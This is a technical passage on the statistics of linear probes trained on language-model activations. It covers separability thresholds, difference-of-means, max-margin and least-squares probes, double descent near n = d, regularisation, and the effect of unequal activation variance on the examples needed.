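The threshold also rises when one label is much more common than the other, even if the labels carry no signal, because the cutoff can place nearly all the points on the majority side. With 90% positives and no signal, Candès and Sur's boundary is at d/n = 0.255, or about 3.9 examples per dimension. In their simulations, all such data sets were separable below about 3.6 examples per dimension, and none were separable above about 4.2.

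The effect is large for rarer classes. If 1% of the labels are positive, the same formula gives a threshold of about 19 examples per dimension. With 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can therefore pick out nearly 800 randomly chosen positives from about 79,000 examples.

Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, trained a classifier on activations from BERT, an early language model, for 6,377 film reviews, of which 2% were negative. The activations had 768 dimensions, so the load was 8.3, about four times Cover's threshold. But random labels with the same imbalance would stay separable up to a load of about 11.5, so a perfect fit to this training set would not have been evidence that the activations encode sentiment. The relevant comparison is between the load and the threshold for the actual class proportions.

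### The threshold for two Gaussian classes

In the Gaussian mixture model, an activation with label y is

x = yη + z,

where the class means are η and −η and the noise z has variance 1 in every dimension. The signal strength s is the length of η, which is the distance from the midpoint to each class mean in units of the noise per dimension. The best possible classifier uses η itself as its direction and has an accuracy of Φ(s), where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. This comes to 84% for s = 1 and 97.7% for s = 2. Real activations have very unequal variances, which changes the numbers of examples below.

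Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, found the separability threshold for this model. Lyu and colleagues later generalised it to unequal classes and a free cutoff. For balanced classes, the largest load at which a hyperplane can separate the data with margin m is

α_c(m, s) = max over ρ of (1 − ρ²)/E[(m − ρs + u)₊²],

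where u is a standard normal variable and ρ is the cosine between the hyperplane's direction and η.

The formula extends Clark and Sompolinsky's argument about shortfalls. If a weight vector of length 1 has a cosine of ρ with the signal, every example starts with an average signed score of ρs. The weight vector must then make up the shortfall of each example whose score is still below m. Its component along η has a squared length of ρ², which leaves 1 − ρ² for fitting the noise. A larger ρ raises the average score but leaves less length for corrections, and the maximum over ρ is the best compromise. When s = 0, a positive ρ has no benefit, and the formula reduces to Gardner's capacity.

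Setting m = 0 gives the separability threshold. The expectation in the denominator is then (1 + ρ²s²)Φ(−ρs) − ρsφ(ρs), where φ is the standard normal density. For s = 1 the best cosine is about 0.61, and the ratio is 0.628/0.170, or about 3.7.

| Signal strength s | Best possible accuracy | Separability threshold α | Examples at d = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 | 8,192 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 2.3 | 9,600 |
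| 1 | 84% | 3.7 | 15,200 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 7.7 | 31,500 |
| 2 | 98% | 20.7 | 84,900 |

The thresholds for s = 0.5 and s = 1 are close to those for logistic labels with a similar best accuracy, so the choice between the two models makes little difference when the signal is weak or moderate.

A perfect fit to balanced classes at five examples per dimension is good evidence of a signal with s above 1, but failing to get a perfect fit is not evidence against a signal. With s = 1 and the same number of examples per dimension, no hyperplane separates the data, yet a difference-of-means probe classifies 82% of new examples correctly, where the best possible is 84%.

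### Held-out accuracy of a difference-of-means probe

That 82% comes from a calculation that needs only a few lines. Suppose the training set has n/2 examples of each class. Half the difference between the two class averages is

w = η + e,

where e is the average of n independent noise vectors. Each coordinate of e has variance 1/n, so the squared length of e is close to d/n. In high dimensions e is also nearly perpendicular to η, so the squared length of w is about s² + d/n. The cosine between the probe's direction and the true one is therefore

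cosine = s/√(s² + d/n).

For a new example, the signed score y(w·x) has mean s² and a standard deviation equal to the length of w. The probe is right when this score is positive, which happens with probability

accuracy = Φ(s²/√(s² + d/n)) = Φ(s × cosine).

This assumes a cutoff at the midpoint between the classes. If the training set is balanced, estimating the midpoint from it shifts the cutoff by about 1/√n standard deviations of the score, which is small unless n is tiny. AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, and by the same reasoning it equals Φ(√2 × s × cosine).

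Training accuracy has a different formula because each training example has contributed to w. The example's own noise makes up 1/n of e, which raises its mean signed score from s² to about s² + d/n. Training accuracy is then Φ(√(s² + d/n)). As n falls, training accuracy rises towards 100% and held-out accuracy falls towards 50%.

The table gives the results for s = 2 and d = 4,096, with the training accuracy on random labels (s = 0) for comparison.

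| n | Load α | Cosine with η | Held-out accuracy | AUROC | Training accuracy | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 67% | 0.73 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 79% | 0.87 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 92% | 0.98 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 8,192 | 2 | 0.94 | 97% | 0.996 | 98% | 76% |

With 1,000 examples, the probe classifies 99.8% of its training set correctly when the labels follow a real signal and 98% when they are random. Training accuracy therefore barely distinguishes a probe that gets 92% of new examples right from one that does no better than chance.

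No other method can beat this held-out accuracy in the same setting. The probability of the training data depends on η only through its length and its dot product with Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its label. This sum therefore contains all the information in the labelled data about the direction of η, and when the classes are balanced, it points in the direction of the difference between the class means. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) proves that classifying by class averages is optimal for any number of equally common Gaussian classes with equal noise in every dimension.

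Someone could do better if they knew in advance that some directions were more likely than others, or if they had extra unlabelled activations. Unlabelled activations help because the two clouds stretch the data along η, which is visible without labels. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, calculated how much unlabelled data can add in this model.

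When the classes are unequal, with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the averaging error depends mostly on the rarer class. The formulas for the cosine and AUROC still hold if n is replaced by

4/(1/n₊ + 1/n₋).

One of Tyagi and Heimersheim's tasks has 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, which are equivalent to about 40 balanced examples. Adding more negatives would help very little, because the equivalent balanced sample can never exceed four times the number of positives.

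The imbalance lowers accuracy more than AUROC, because the midpoint between the class averages is no longer a good cutoff. The average of the few positives is much noisier than the average of the many negatives, and this moves the cutoff towards the positive side, so the probe misses positives. Lyu and colleagues found the same pattern for support vector machines. In simulations with 100 examples in 200 dimensions, the error rate on the rarer class approached 100% as its share shrank, while the error rate on the common class approached zero. Moving the cutoff evened out the two error rates without changing the classifier's direction.

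### No jump at two examples per dimension

The accuracy formula does not change at n = 2d. With s = 2 and d = 4,096, held-out accuracy is 97.02% at n = 8,000 and 97.05% at n = 8,400, while the probability that a hyperplane can separate random labels drops from about 98% to about 1%. The real labels remain separable over this range because their threshold is at about 84,900 examples. The difference-of-means probe comes within a fraction of a percentage point of the best possible accuracy well before n reaches that threshold.

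Useful prediction starts much earlier. When n is small, the length of w is close to √(d/n), so a new example's signed score has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of about √(d/n). The mean overtakes the standard deviation at

n ≈ d/s⁴.

The formula uses the fourth power of s because the signal affects both the probe's direction and the new example. For s = 2 and d = 4,096, it gives 256 examples, and a probe trained on that many is right 81% of the time. Doubling s to 4 reduces the number to 16, with an accuracy of 83%. The rule of thumb is meant for signals with s above 1. For weaker signals, the best possible accuracy is below 84%, and d/s⁴ examples bring the probe close to that limit.

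The exact formula also gives the number of examples needed for a chosen accuracy. If z is the point at which Φ(z) equals that accuracy, then

n = d·z²/(s²(s² − z²)),

provided s is greater than z. For 90% accuracy, z is 1.28.

| Signal strength s | Examples for 90% accuracy at d = 4,096 | Load α | Cosine with η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4,900 | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 710 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
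| 4 | 30 | 0.007 | 0.32 |

All four probes would fit random labels perfectly, or nearly so, if trained to fit as closely as possible. The number of examples they need differs by a factor of more than 160, almost entirely because of signal strength. A researcher therefore needs an estimate of s as well as the load to predict whether a small training set will be enough.

A probe can predict well even when its direction is far from η, as the last column shows. Accuracy is Φ(s × cosine), so a probe with 90% accuracy has a cosine of 1.28/s, which falls as the signal gets stronger. With s = 4 and 64 examples, a probe gets 96% of new examples right even though its direction is 63 degrees away from η, because the classes are so far apart that finding part of the signal is enough to separate most examples.

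The probe's cosine with η reaches 0.71, or 45 degrees, when n = d/s². For s = 4 and d = 4,096, that takes 256 examples, whereas useful prediction begins at 16. A researcher who doesn't know η can estimate the cosine by training two probes on separate halves of the data. Their errors are independent and almost perpendicular, so the cosine between the two probes is about s²/(s² + d/n), where n is the number of examples in each half. The square root of this value is each probe's cosine with η. If the cosine between the two probes is 0.2, each has a cosine of about 0.45 with η.

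This check measures only the error from having few examples. If the training labels correlate with some other property of the text, the probes trained on the two halves will both find the same mixture of the labeled property and the other one.

### What a perfect fit costs

Probes designed to fit every training example do somewhat worse on new examples in this model. The most important case is the support vector machine, or max-margin probe, because logistic regression converges to it when a hyperplane separates the data and training has no penalty. Deng and colleagues explain that gradient descent on the logistic loss then keeps lengthening the weight vector while its direction approaches that of the widest margin. Lyu and colleagues show that the same happens as the penalty shrinks to zero.

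The formula for α_c(m, s) is enough to predict the result. At a given load α, the margin is the value of m at which α_c(m, s) falls to α. The probe's cosine with η is the ρ at which the maximum in the formula occurs for that m, and held-out accuracy is Φ(ρs). For s = 2 and d = 4,096, the results are as follows.

| n | Cosine with η | Held-out accuracy | Difference-of-means accuracy | Margin | Margin on random labels |
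|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 | 67% | 67% | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| 200 | 0.39 | 78% | 79% | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 90% | 92% | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.77 | 94% | 97% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 84,900 | 0.83 | 95% | 98% | 0 | not separable |

With 50 or 200 examples, the two probes are almost equally good. At such low loads, nearly every training point lies exactly on the margin, and all the points have similar weights in the sum that makes up w, much as in an average. As the load rises, the max-margin probe gives increasing weight to the examples that are hardest to classify. The noise in these examples points towards the other class, so fitting them pulls the direction away from η. At the separability threshold, with 84,900 examples, the max-margin probe still makes about twice as many errors as the difference-of-means probe.

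The margin shrinks as prediction improves, even though textbooks associate wide margins with good generalisation. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in *The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers*, where labels follow a noisy linear rule. In their simulations with 800 dimensions, adding examples lowered both the test error and the margin until the data stopped being separable. A standard margin-based bound on test error stayed above 100% throughout, so it put no useful limit on the classifier's error.

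At low load, random labels allow nearly as wide a margin as real ones (last column). With 50 examples, the real signal widens the margin only from 9.0 to 9.2, even though the probe already predicts better than chance. With 1,000 examples, it widens the margin noticeably, from 1.8 to 2.5.

Lyu and colleagues also worked out that a typical training example has the signed score a new example would have, except that any score below m is raised to m. The scores of new examples form two overlapping bell curves. In the training scores, a gap replaces the overlap, and the scores that would have fallen there pile up at its two edges. In a simulation with 10,000 examples in 4,000 dimensions, a signal strength of 1.75 and 15% positives, more than half of the positives ended up exactly on the margin. The predicted shape also fitted the film reviews, a set of image features and measurements of gene activity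 in single cells.

A logistic probe's probabilities are too extreme. If the data are separable and training has no penalty, the weights keep growing and every probability approaches 0 or 1, including those for new examples that the probe gets wrong. Zhao and colleagues prove that with enough data to prevent separation, the weights are finite but still too large on average, by a factor that depends on the load and the signal strength. A monitor that raises an alarm when the probe's probability reaches 99% would therefore raise it on examples whose true probability is lower. Scaling up all the weights by the same factor does not change how the probe ranks examples, so this bias alone does not affect AUROC.

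A penalty on large weights moves the probe from one kind of direction to the other. When λ is very large, the weights stay close to zero, where the logistic loss pulls equally hard on every example. For balanced classes the solution is then approximately

w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ/(2λ),

which points in the difference-of-means direction. Thrampoulidis and colleagues note the same equivalence for least squares with an infinitely strong penalty. With a very small λ and separable data, logistic regression ends up at the max-margin direction instead, and intermediate values give directions in between.

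For two balanced Gaussian classes with equal variances, more regularisation is therefore better, and the best available probe can be one that misclassifies some of its training examples. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) reports that a strong penalty brings the test error close to the lowest achievable for balanced clusters. Without a penalty, the error curve has a sharp corner at the load where the training data stop being separable.

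## Double descent and the number of labelled examples

The error curve of an unpenalised logistic probe has only a corner, but a least-squares probe can do much worse. As labelled examples are added, its test error falls, rises to a peak where the number of examples equals the number of dimensions, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is at a load of 1, half of Cover's threshold, because least squares has to match the labels' exact values and not only their signs.

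### Why the error peaks at n = d

The peak is easiest to derive when the targets are numbers and not classes. Suppose that x has d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1 and that y = β·x plus noise with variance σ². When n is below d, least squares takes the shortest weight vector w that fits the training data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero ends at the same vector, as Nakkiran (2019) explains in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*. For large d, the expected test error on top of the unavoidable σ² is about

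(1 − n/d)‖β‖² + σ²n/(d − n) for n < d,

σ²d/(n − d) for n > d.

The ‖β‖² term comes from the part of β that the training set doesn't determine, since n examples span only n of the d dimensions and w lies in that span. The σ² terms come from fitting noise and grow without limit as n approaches d from either side.

Nakkiran derives the noise term for n < d by adding examples one at a time. Let σ²F be the squared length of the part of w produced by noise so far. The label of a new example contains fresh noise with variance σ², and the noise already in w adds a prediction error with variance σ²F. The least-squares update must correct both without changing the fit to the earlier examples, so it can only change w along the part of the new example that lies outside their span. That part has a squared length of about d − n. A shorter part requires a larger change in w, and each new example increases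 σ²F by about σ²(1 + F)/(d − n). Adding up these increases gives F = n/(d − n).

In 4,096 dimensions, a new example has a squared length of about 4,096. If 4,095 examples came before it, only about 1 of that squared length lies outside their span, so fitting a small error in its label requires a large change in the weights.

Nakkiran's simulations, with d = 1,000, σ = 0.1 and a β of length 1, closely matched the formulas, which give the following values.

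| n | Unseen signal | Fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1,010 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Increasing the number of labelled examples from 900 to 990 would raise the error fivefold from 0.19, to the level of a model that always predicts zero. The error doesn't return to 0.19 until there are about 1,053 labelled examples.

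The eigenvalues of the sample covariance matrix show the same effect. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the training examples along one direction, and the noise term equals σ²/n times the sum of the reciprocals of the nonzero eigenvalues. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but in a finite sample the nonzero eigenvalues range from about (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))². The lower end is 0.09 at n = 2d, 0.002 at n = 1.1d, and zero at n = d. Least squares divides by these eigenvalues, so it amplifies the noise most in the directions where the examples happen to vary least.

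*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) proves an exact version for every n and d. The expected error is infinite when n is within 1 of d, because a few training sets produce enormous weights. A single experiment gives a finite error, though usually a large one. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives how the error varies around its mean and uses the resulting confidence intervals to confirm that more data can raise the error.

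### The accuracy of a least-squares probe

The peak also appears with class labels. For the two Gaussian classes of the previous section, with equal numbers of examples and no cutoff, multiplying each activation by its label gives n signed examples. If n is below d, the shortest least-squares solution gives every signed example a score of exactly 1, so the weight vector must be perpendicular to the difference between any two of them.

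These differences contain only noise, because the signal η is the same in every signed example and cancels. They span n − 1 random dimensions, and the least-squares direction is what remains of the difference-of-means direction after removing them. The removal shrinks both the squared length of that direction and its dot product with η by a factor of about 1 − n/d. The cosine with η therefore becomes

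cosine = s/√(s² + d/n) × √(1 − n/d) for n < d.

The first factor is the cosine of the difference-of-means probe. When n is greater than d, least squares multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the within-class sample covariance, and the second factor becomes √(1 − d/n). Held-out accuracy is Φ(s × cosine), as before. The table compares three probes for s = 2 and d = 4,096.

| n | Load α | Least squares | Max-margin | Difference of means |
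|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.05 | 78% | 78% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | 88% | 92% | 95% |
| 3,900 | 0.95 | 65% | 93% | 96% |
| 4,096 | 1 | 50% | 93% | 96% |
| 4,300 | 1.05 | 65% | 93% | 96% |
| 8,192 | 2 | 91% | 94% | 97% |
| 20,000 | 4.9 | 96% | 95% | 97% |

The least-squares probe's accuracy starts to fall long before n = d. It peaks at 89% with about 1,270 examples and doesn't return to that level until about 7,260. The peak comes earlier when the signal is stronger, at a load n/d of 1/(1 + √(1 + s²)), which is 0.31 for s = 2 and 0.20 for s = 4. Moving the cutoff can't restore the accuracy because the probe's direction is wrong, and AUROC falls to 0.5 along with accuracy.

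The peak can occur even when every label is correct. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, studied labels that follow an exact linear rule, the sign of a weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates. Unpenalised least squares had an error of 50% at n = d. No linear function equals +1 everywhere on one side of a hyperplane and −1 everywhere on the other, so even the best linear fit misses part of the labels, and that part acts as noise. Here it makes up 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the labels' variance.

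### From peaking to double descent

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the peak to 1989, when Vallet and colleagues trained minimum-norm least-squares classifiers on artificial data and plotted test error against the number of examples. They found double descent and showed that regularisation helps. In 1990 Opper and colleagues analysed it using statistical physics. They showed that in particular settings, as the dimension goes to infinity, the classifier improves as soon as the load moves away from 1 in either direction.

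Researchers in pattern recognition called the effect peaking and observed it in the pseudo-Fisher linear discriminant, another name for the minimum-norm least-squares classifier. Raudys and Duin explained it in 1998 for two Gaussian classes. According to the summary of their account in *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), more examples improve the estimated class means, but while n is below d they also increase the number of eigenvalues the method must estimate, which makes the eigenvalue estimates worse. The method divides by these eigenvalues, many of which are small, so slight errors in them can change the result a lot. In 2000 Duin published curves for real data, with the number of features on the horizontal axis.

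The name "double descent" dates from 2019, when Mikhail Belkin and three co-authors described the same shape in linear models, random forests and two-layer neural networks. Loog and colleagues wrote their letter to the journal because Belkin's group had reported that the shape had been overlooked historically, but they agreed that the group's findings went well beyond least squares.

### More features or more examples

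Many double-descent plots fix the number of examples n and increase the number of features d (the coordinates that the model may use). When a researcher probes one layer, d is fixed and n grows. Both curves can peak at n = d, but adding a feature may also add signal, which changes the rest of the curve.

An example from Belkin and colleagues has 40 training examples and 100 possible features, with a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. Their formula gives a squared test error of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20 features chosen at random, and infinity with 40. The error is lowest, at 0.67, with all 100 features. If someone could add the features in order of usefulness, the best number would be at most 40. So the benefit of using many more features than training examples depends on not knowing which features matter.

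Max-margin classifiers show a similar dependence. One simulation by Montanari and colleagues used 400 training examples and spread the signal equally across 800 features. Beyond the separability threshold, test error fell a second time because each added feature brought more signal. Once the classifier had all 800 informative features, test error rose as uninformative ones were added.

Deng and colleagues also found double descent in logistic regression as the number of features grew, with the error curve turning at the model's separability threshold. When every feature carried the same amount of signal, training on more examples reduced the error at every number of features. When later features carried less signal, the error curves for different training set sizes crossed, and with 40% of the features the largest training set gave the highest error.

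That crossing is weak evidence that more labels can hurt a logistic probe. In the formula for the case where later features carry less signal, the signal in the chosen features depends on the ratio of features to examples. With 40% of the features chosen, tripling the number of examples therefore cuts their share of the total signal from 79% to 49%. Adding labels doesn't reduce the signal available to a probe on a fixed layer.

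### Classifiers without a peak at n = d

The max-margin column in the table shows no dip at n = d. Older work had suggested this, as Viering and Loog report that the support vector machine didn't peak in Duin's experiments or Opper's calculations. The max-margin simulations of Montanari and colleagues, described in the previous section, also showed no peak.

The number of equations each method has to satisfy explains more of the contrast than the type of error being measured. At n = d = 4,096 and s = 2, a least-squares probe has to satisfy 4,096 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which leaves no freedom. The max-margin hyperplane has only about 1,950 examples exactly on its margin, and the others just have to lie beyond it. Montanari and colleagues attribute the contrast partly to squared error being unbounded, so that it can diverge at the interpolation point and must then fall, while classification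 error can't exceed 100%. This can't be the full explanation, because the classification error of a least-squares probe is also bounded, yet it peaks.

Logistic regression and the support vector machine change behaviour at the separability threshold. In *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture*, Mignacco, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) computed the error of several probes on two Gaussian clusters and checked the results against simulations with 1,000 dimensions. With almost no penalty, the error under squared loss peaked at a load of 1, while the errors under logistic loss and the support vector machine's hinge loss had a kink at the load where the clusters stopped being separable.

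In their main example s is 1, so the kink is at a load of about 3.7. At a load of 1, the formulas give unpenalised logistic regression 70% accuracy and least squares 50%. At 3.7, they give logistic regression 73% and least squares 78%. Mignacco and colleagues cite a proof by Mai and Liao that least squares is the best unpenalised convex loss for two equal clusters once the data are no longer separable. Replacing least squares with logistic regression therefore helps near n = d but can lower accuracy at higher loads.

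The form of the loss also matters. Viering and Loog cite work by Spigler and colleagues in which a squared hinge loss did produce a peak as the number of features changed, typically where n was larger than the number of features.

### How to remove the peak

Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights to least squares and minimises

(1/n)·Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖².

The ridge penalty changes each direction's multiplier from 1/eigenvalue to 1/(eigenvalue + λ), so no multiplier exceeds 1/λ. In the two-class model, the ridge probe's cosine equals the difference-of-means cosine times the ratio of the multipliers' mean to their root mean square. This ratio is 1 if all the multipliers are equal and close to 0 if a few are far larger than the rest. For s = 2 and n = d = 4,096, the model gives these accuracies.

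| Penalty λ | Held-out accuracy at n = d |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 67% |
| 0.01 | 78% |
| 0.1 | 89% |
| 1 | 95% |
| Very large | 96% |

The scale of λ is easy to get wrong. Many programs add the penalty to the sum of the squared errors rather than to their mean, which divides the penalty's effect by n. A coefficient of 1 then corresponds to a λ of 0.00024, and the probe gets only 62% right.

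Mignacco and colleagues found the same smoothing for all three losses. As the penalty grew, the peak in the squared loss and the kinks in the other two disappeared. Very large penalties were best only for clusters of equal size. For unequal clusters a moderate penalty worked better, because a very large one made the probe assign every example to the bigger class. The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero but doesn't apply to the cutoff, so eventually the cutoff alone decides the prediction. The direction of the weights still approaches the difference of means, so the ranking of examples can remain good. In their simulations, a difference-of-means probe with a well-chosen cutoff reached the lowest achievable error for unequal clusters too.

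A large penalty isn't always right even when the classes are balanced. For the exact linear rule that Aubin and colleagues studied, the best λ for squared loss was 0.57/α, which shrinks as examples are added. The constant 0.57 is π/2 − 1, the ratio of the label variance that a linear function misses to the variance it explains. Larger penalties removed the peak but left the probe far from the optimum when there were many examples. Logistic regression with a tuned penalty came within about 0.001 percentage points of the lowest possible error on the same data. Viering and Loog also warn that ridge regression's performance is very sensitive to λ, so a researcher has to tune it separately for each training-set size.

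Early stopping works in much the same way as ridge regression. Gradient descent from zero first fits the directions with large eigenvalues and hardly moves along those with small eigenvalues. After t steps of size ε, the result is roughly that of ridge regression with λ = 1/(εt). A thousand steps of size 0.25 correspond to a λ of about 0.004, which would give about 73% accuracy at n = d in the example above. Stopping after a few dozen steps would give much higher accuracy.

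Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that ordinary regularisation, including early stopping, explains why double descent rarely appears when people train large neural networks in practice. A least-squares probe is less protected from double descent because standard software solves the equations directly, giving the solution that gradient descent would reach if run to convergence.

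Averaging several probes also removes the peak. Suppose someone divides the 4,096 examples into four groups of 1,024, fits an unpenalised least-squares probe to each group, and averages the four weight vectors. Each probe has a load of 0.25 and is 89% accurate. The probes share the same signal, but their errors are independent and partly cancel, so the averaged probe is 95% accurate. A single least-squares probe trained on all 4,096 examples would perform at chance.

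Some remedies work by moving n away from d, even though they add no new information about the labels. Loog and colleagues describe experiments in which Skurichina and Duin improved a least-squares classifier at n = d by adding features of pure noise. Viering and Loog mention another method, which adds noisy copies of the training examples.

### Probes trained near n = d

The cases below apply the two-class formulas, with s = 2, to situations a researcher could encounter. The results are predictions from the Gaussian model, not measurements on language-model activations. There is some reason to expect similar curves in practice, since Duin saw the peak in real data and *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* reports that the Gaussian theory captured learning curves for real binary classification tasks.

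Cross-validation can accidentally make the number of training examples equal the number of dimensions, where test error peaks. With 5,120 examples and 4,096 dimensions, each round of five-fold cross-validation trains on 4,096 examples. An unpenalised least-squares probe would score about 50% in every round, and the researcher might conclude that the layer doesn't encode the concept. The same kind of probe would score 79% if trained on all 5,120 examples.

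Comparisons between models of different widths have a similar problem. Suppose a concept has the same signal strength in Gemma 2 9B, with 3,584 dimensions, and in Gemma 4 31B, with 5,376. With 3,500 examples, a least-squares probe would score about 61% on the smaller model and 84% on the larger. The gap comes entirely from how close the number of examples is to each model's width. Difference-of-means probes would score about 96% on both.

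Reducing the number of dimensions moves the peak to a smaller number of labelled examples. If a researcher computes 500 principal components (the directions of greatest variance) from a large unlabelled set of activations and keeps only those, the test error of an unpenalised least-squares probe peaks at 500 labelled examples. With the full width of 4,096, the peak would be at 4,096 examples.

The refined difference-of-means probe that multiplies by an inverse covariance matrix has the same problem when n is close to d. If n is above d and the covariance comes from the labelled examples within each class, the probe finds the same direction as least squares. When n is only slightly larger than d, the matrix has an inverse, so the software raises no error, but the matrix's small eigenvalues make the direction almost useless. Adding a constant to the diagonal of the matrix has the same effect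 as a ridge penalty. Estimating the covariance from many unlabelled activations also helps, provided there are well over d of them.

Logistic regression with a penalty, the most common recipe, has no special difficulty at n = d. Even a very small penalty keeps the probe some distance from the max-margin direction. In one example with separable data, Mignacco and colleagues found that the logistic probe's error had still not converged to its max-margin value at the smallest penalties they tried. A plain difference-of-means probe doesn't invert a covariance matrix, and its error has no peak at any load.

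## Activations with unequal variance and reduced rank

The accuracy formulas so far assume that the noise has the same variance in every dimension. In a real model, activations vary thousands of times more in some directions than in others. Unequal variance can change the number of examples a probe needs by a factor of several hundred, but it does not change the separability threshold.

### Only the rank moves the threshold

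Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix A doesn't change the threshold, because the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give each new point Ax the same score that w gave x.

A matrix without an inverse flattens the data into fewer dimensions, which lowers the threshold. If the activations span only r dimensions, the part of w outside that span never affects a score. For points in general position within the span, r therefore replaces d in Cover's count, and the threshold for balanced random labels is 2r. Keeping 200 principal components of a 4,096-dimensional layer reduces the threshold from 8,192 examples to 400.

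A direction with a millionth of the average variance adds as much to Cover's count as any other direction. A hyperplane can use that direction only by giving it a very large weight. Weight penalties or early stopping can prevent this, so a regularised probe may fail to fit random labels even when the number of examples is well below the threshold.

Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, asked whether the training loss on random labels also matches the Gaussian theory. They proved three results for large n and d at a fixed load:

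- If the data form several Gaussian clusters with different means but the same covariance Σ, the training loss is the same as for a single Gaussian cloud with covariance Σ. This holds for any convex loss that treats the two labels symmetrically.
- If there is also no penalty and Σ has full rank, the loss doesn't depend on Σ either. The proof uses the change of variables above. Σ survives only in the penalty, which becomes (λ/2)‖Σ^(−1/2)w‖² in the new coordinates.
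- For least squares with a vanishing penalty, the clusters can even have different covariances. Half the mean squared error is always ½(1 − 1/α) above a load of 1, and zero below it.

Gerace and colleagues then trained classifiers on random labels for three image collections: handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small greyscale photographs (CIFAR-10). They passed the digits and photographs through random nonlinear features, and the clothing through a wavelet transform. With almost no regularization penalty, the training losses for all three followed the curve for equal-variance Gaussian data, under both squared loss and hinge loss. With a larger penalty, the losses followed the curve for Gaussian data with the same covariance as each collection. They produced only a small mismatch by mixing two clusters with very different covariances.

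This is good evidence that Gaussian theory describes how well a linear classifier can memorise, although the tests used image features rather than language-model activations. It has no bearing on prediction, because random labels are unpredictable. When the labels are real, the covariance Σ affects accuracy. The accuracy that Montanari and colleagues derived for max-margin classifiers depends on how much of the signal lies along each eigenvector of Σ. Their proof requires all the eigenvalues to stay between two fixed constants, so it does not cover activations with the dominant directions found in many language models.

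### Accuracy and effective dimension

Suppose that x = yη + z as before, but the noise z now has covariance Σ. Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, give the accuracy of any direction w with the cutoff at the midpoint:

accuracy = Φ(w·η/√(wᵀΣw)).

The numerator is the average signed score of a new example, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that score. With n balanced examples, the difference-of-means direction is w = η + e, where the error e has covariance Σ/n. The numerator is then close to ‖η‖². The variance wᵀΣw has two main parts. The first, ηᵀΣη, is the noise of a new example along the concept direction. The second, eᵀΣe, is the noise that the probe picks up because its direction is wrong, and its average is tr(Σ²)/n, where tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of Σ. The eigenvalues appear squared because a high-variance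 direction does damage twice, once in the estimate of w and again in the new example. So

accuracy = Φ(‖η‖²/√(ηᵀΣη + tr(Σ²)/n)).

Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen (2025), in *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework*, proved error bounds that contain the same ratio. Their upper bound also covers non-Gaussian noise with light tails.

Let σ² = ηᵀΣη/‖η‖² be the variance along the concept direction, and measure the signal strength in units of σ, so that s = ‖η‖/σ. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by σ² gives

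accuracy = Φ(s²/√(s² + d_eff/n)), with d_eff = tr(Σ²)/σ⁴.

This is the equal-variance formula with the effective dimension d_eff in place of d. Useful prediction therefore begins at about d_eff/s⁴ examples. Two concepts in the same layer can have very different effective dimensions, because σ depends on the concept's direction.

### Two concepts in one layer

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that the eigenvalues of activation covariances in transformers fall off roughly as a power law, with exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3. A realistic example is therefore a layer with 4,096 dimensions whose j-th largest eigenvalue is vⱼ = j^(−1.25). Its first principal component has 24% of the variance, its hundredth has 0.08%, and tr(Σ²) is 1.34.

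Suppose one concept shifts the activations along the 10th principal component and another along the 100th, both with s = 2. A probe that used the right direction would be 97.7% accurate on either. The effective dimension is 424 for the first concept and about 134,000 for the second. To reach 90% accuracy, a difference-of-means probe needs about 74 examples for the first and 23,000 for the second. With equal variances, it would need 710 for either. In this layer, the effective dimension exceeds 4,096 for any concept that shifts the activations along a component beyond about the 25th.

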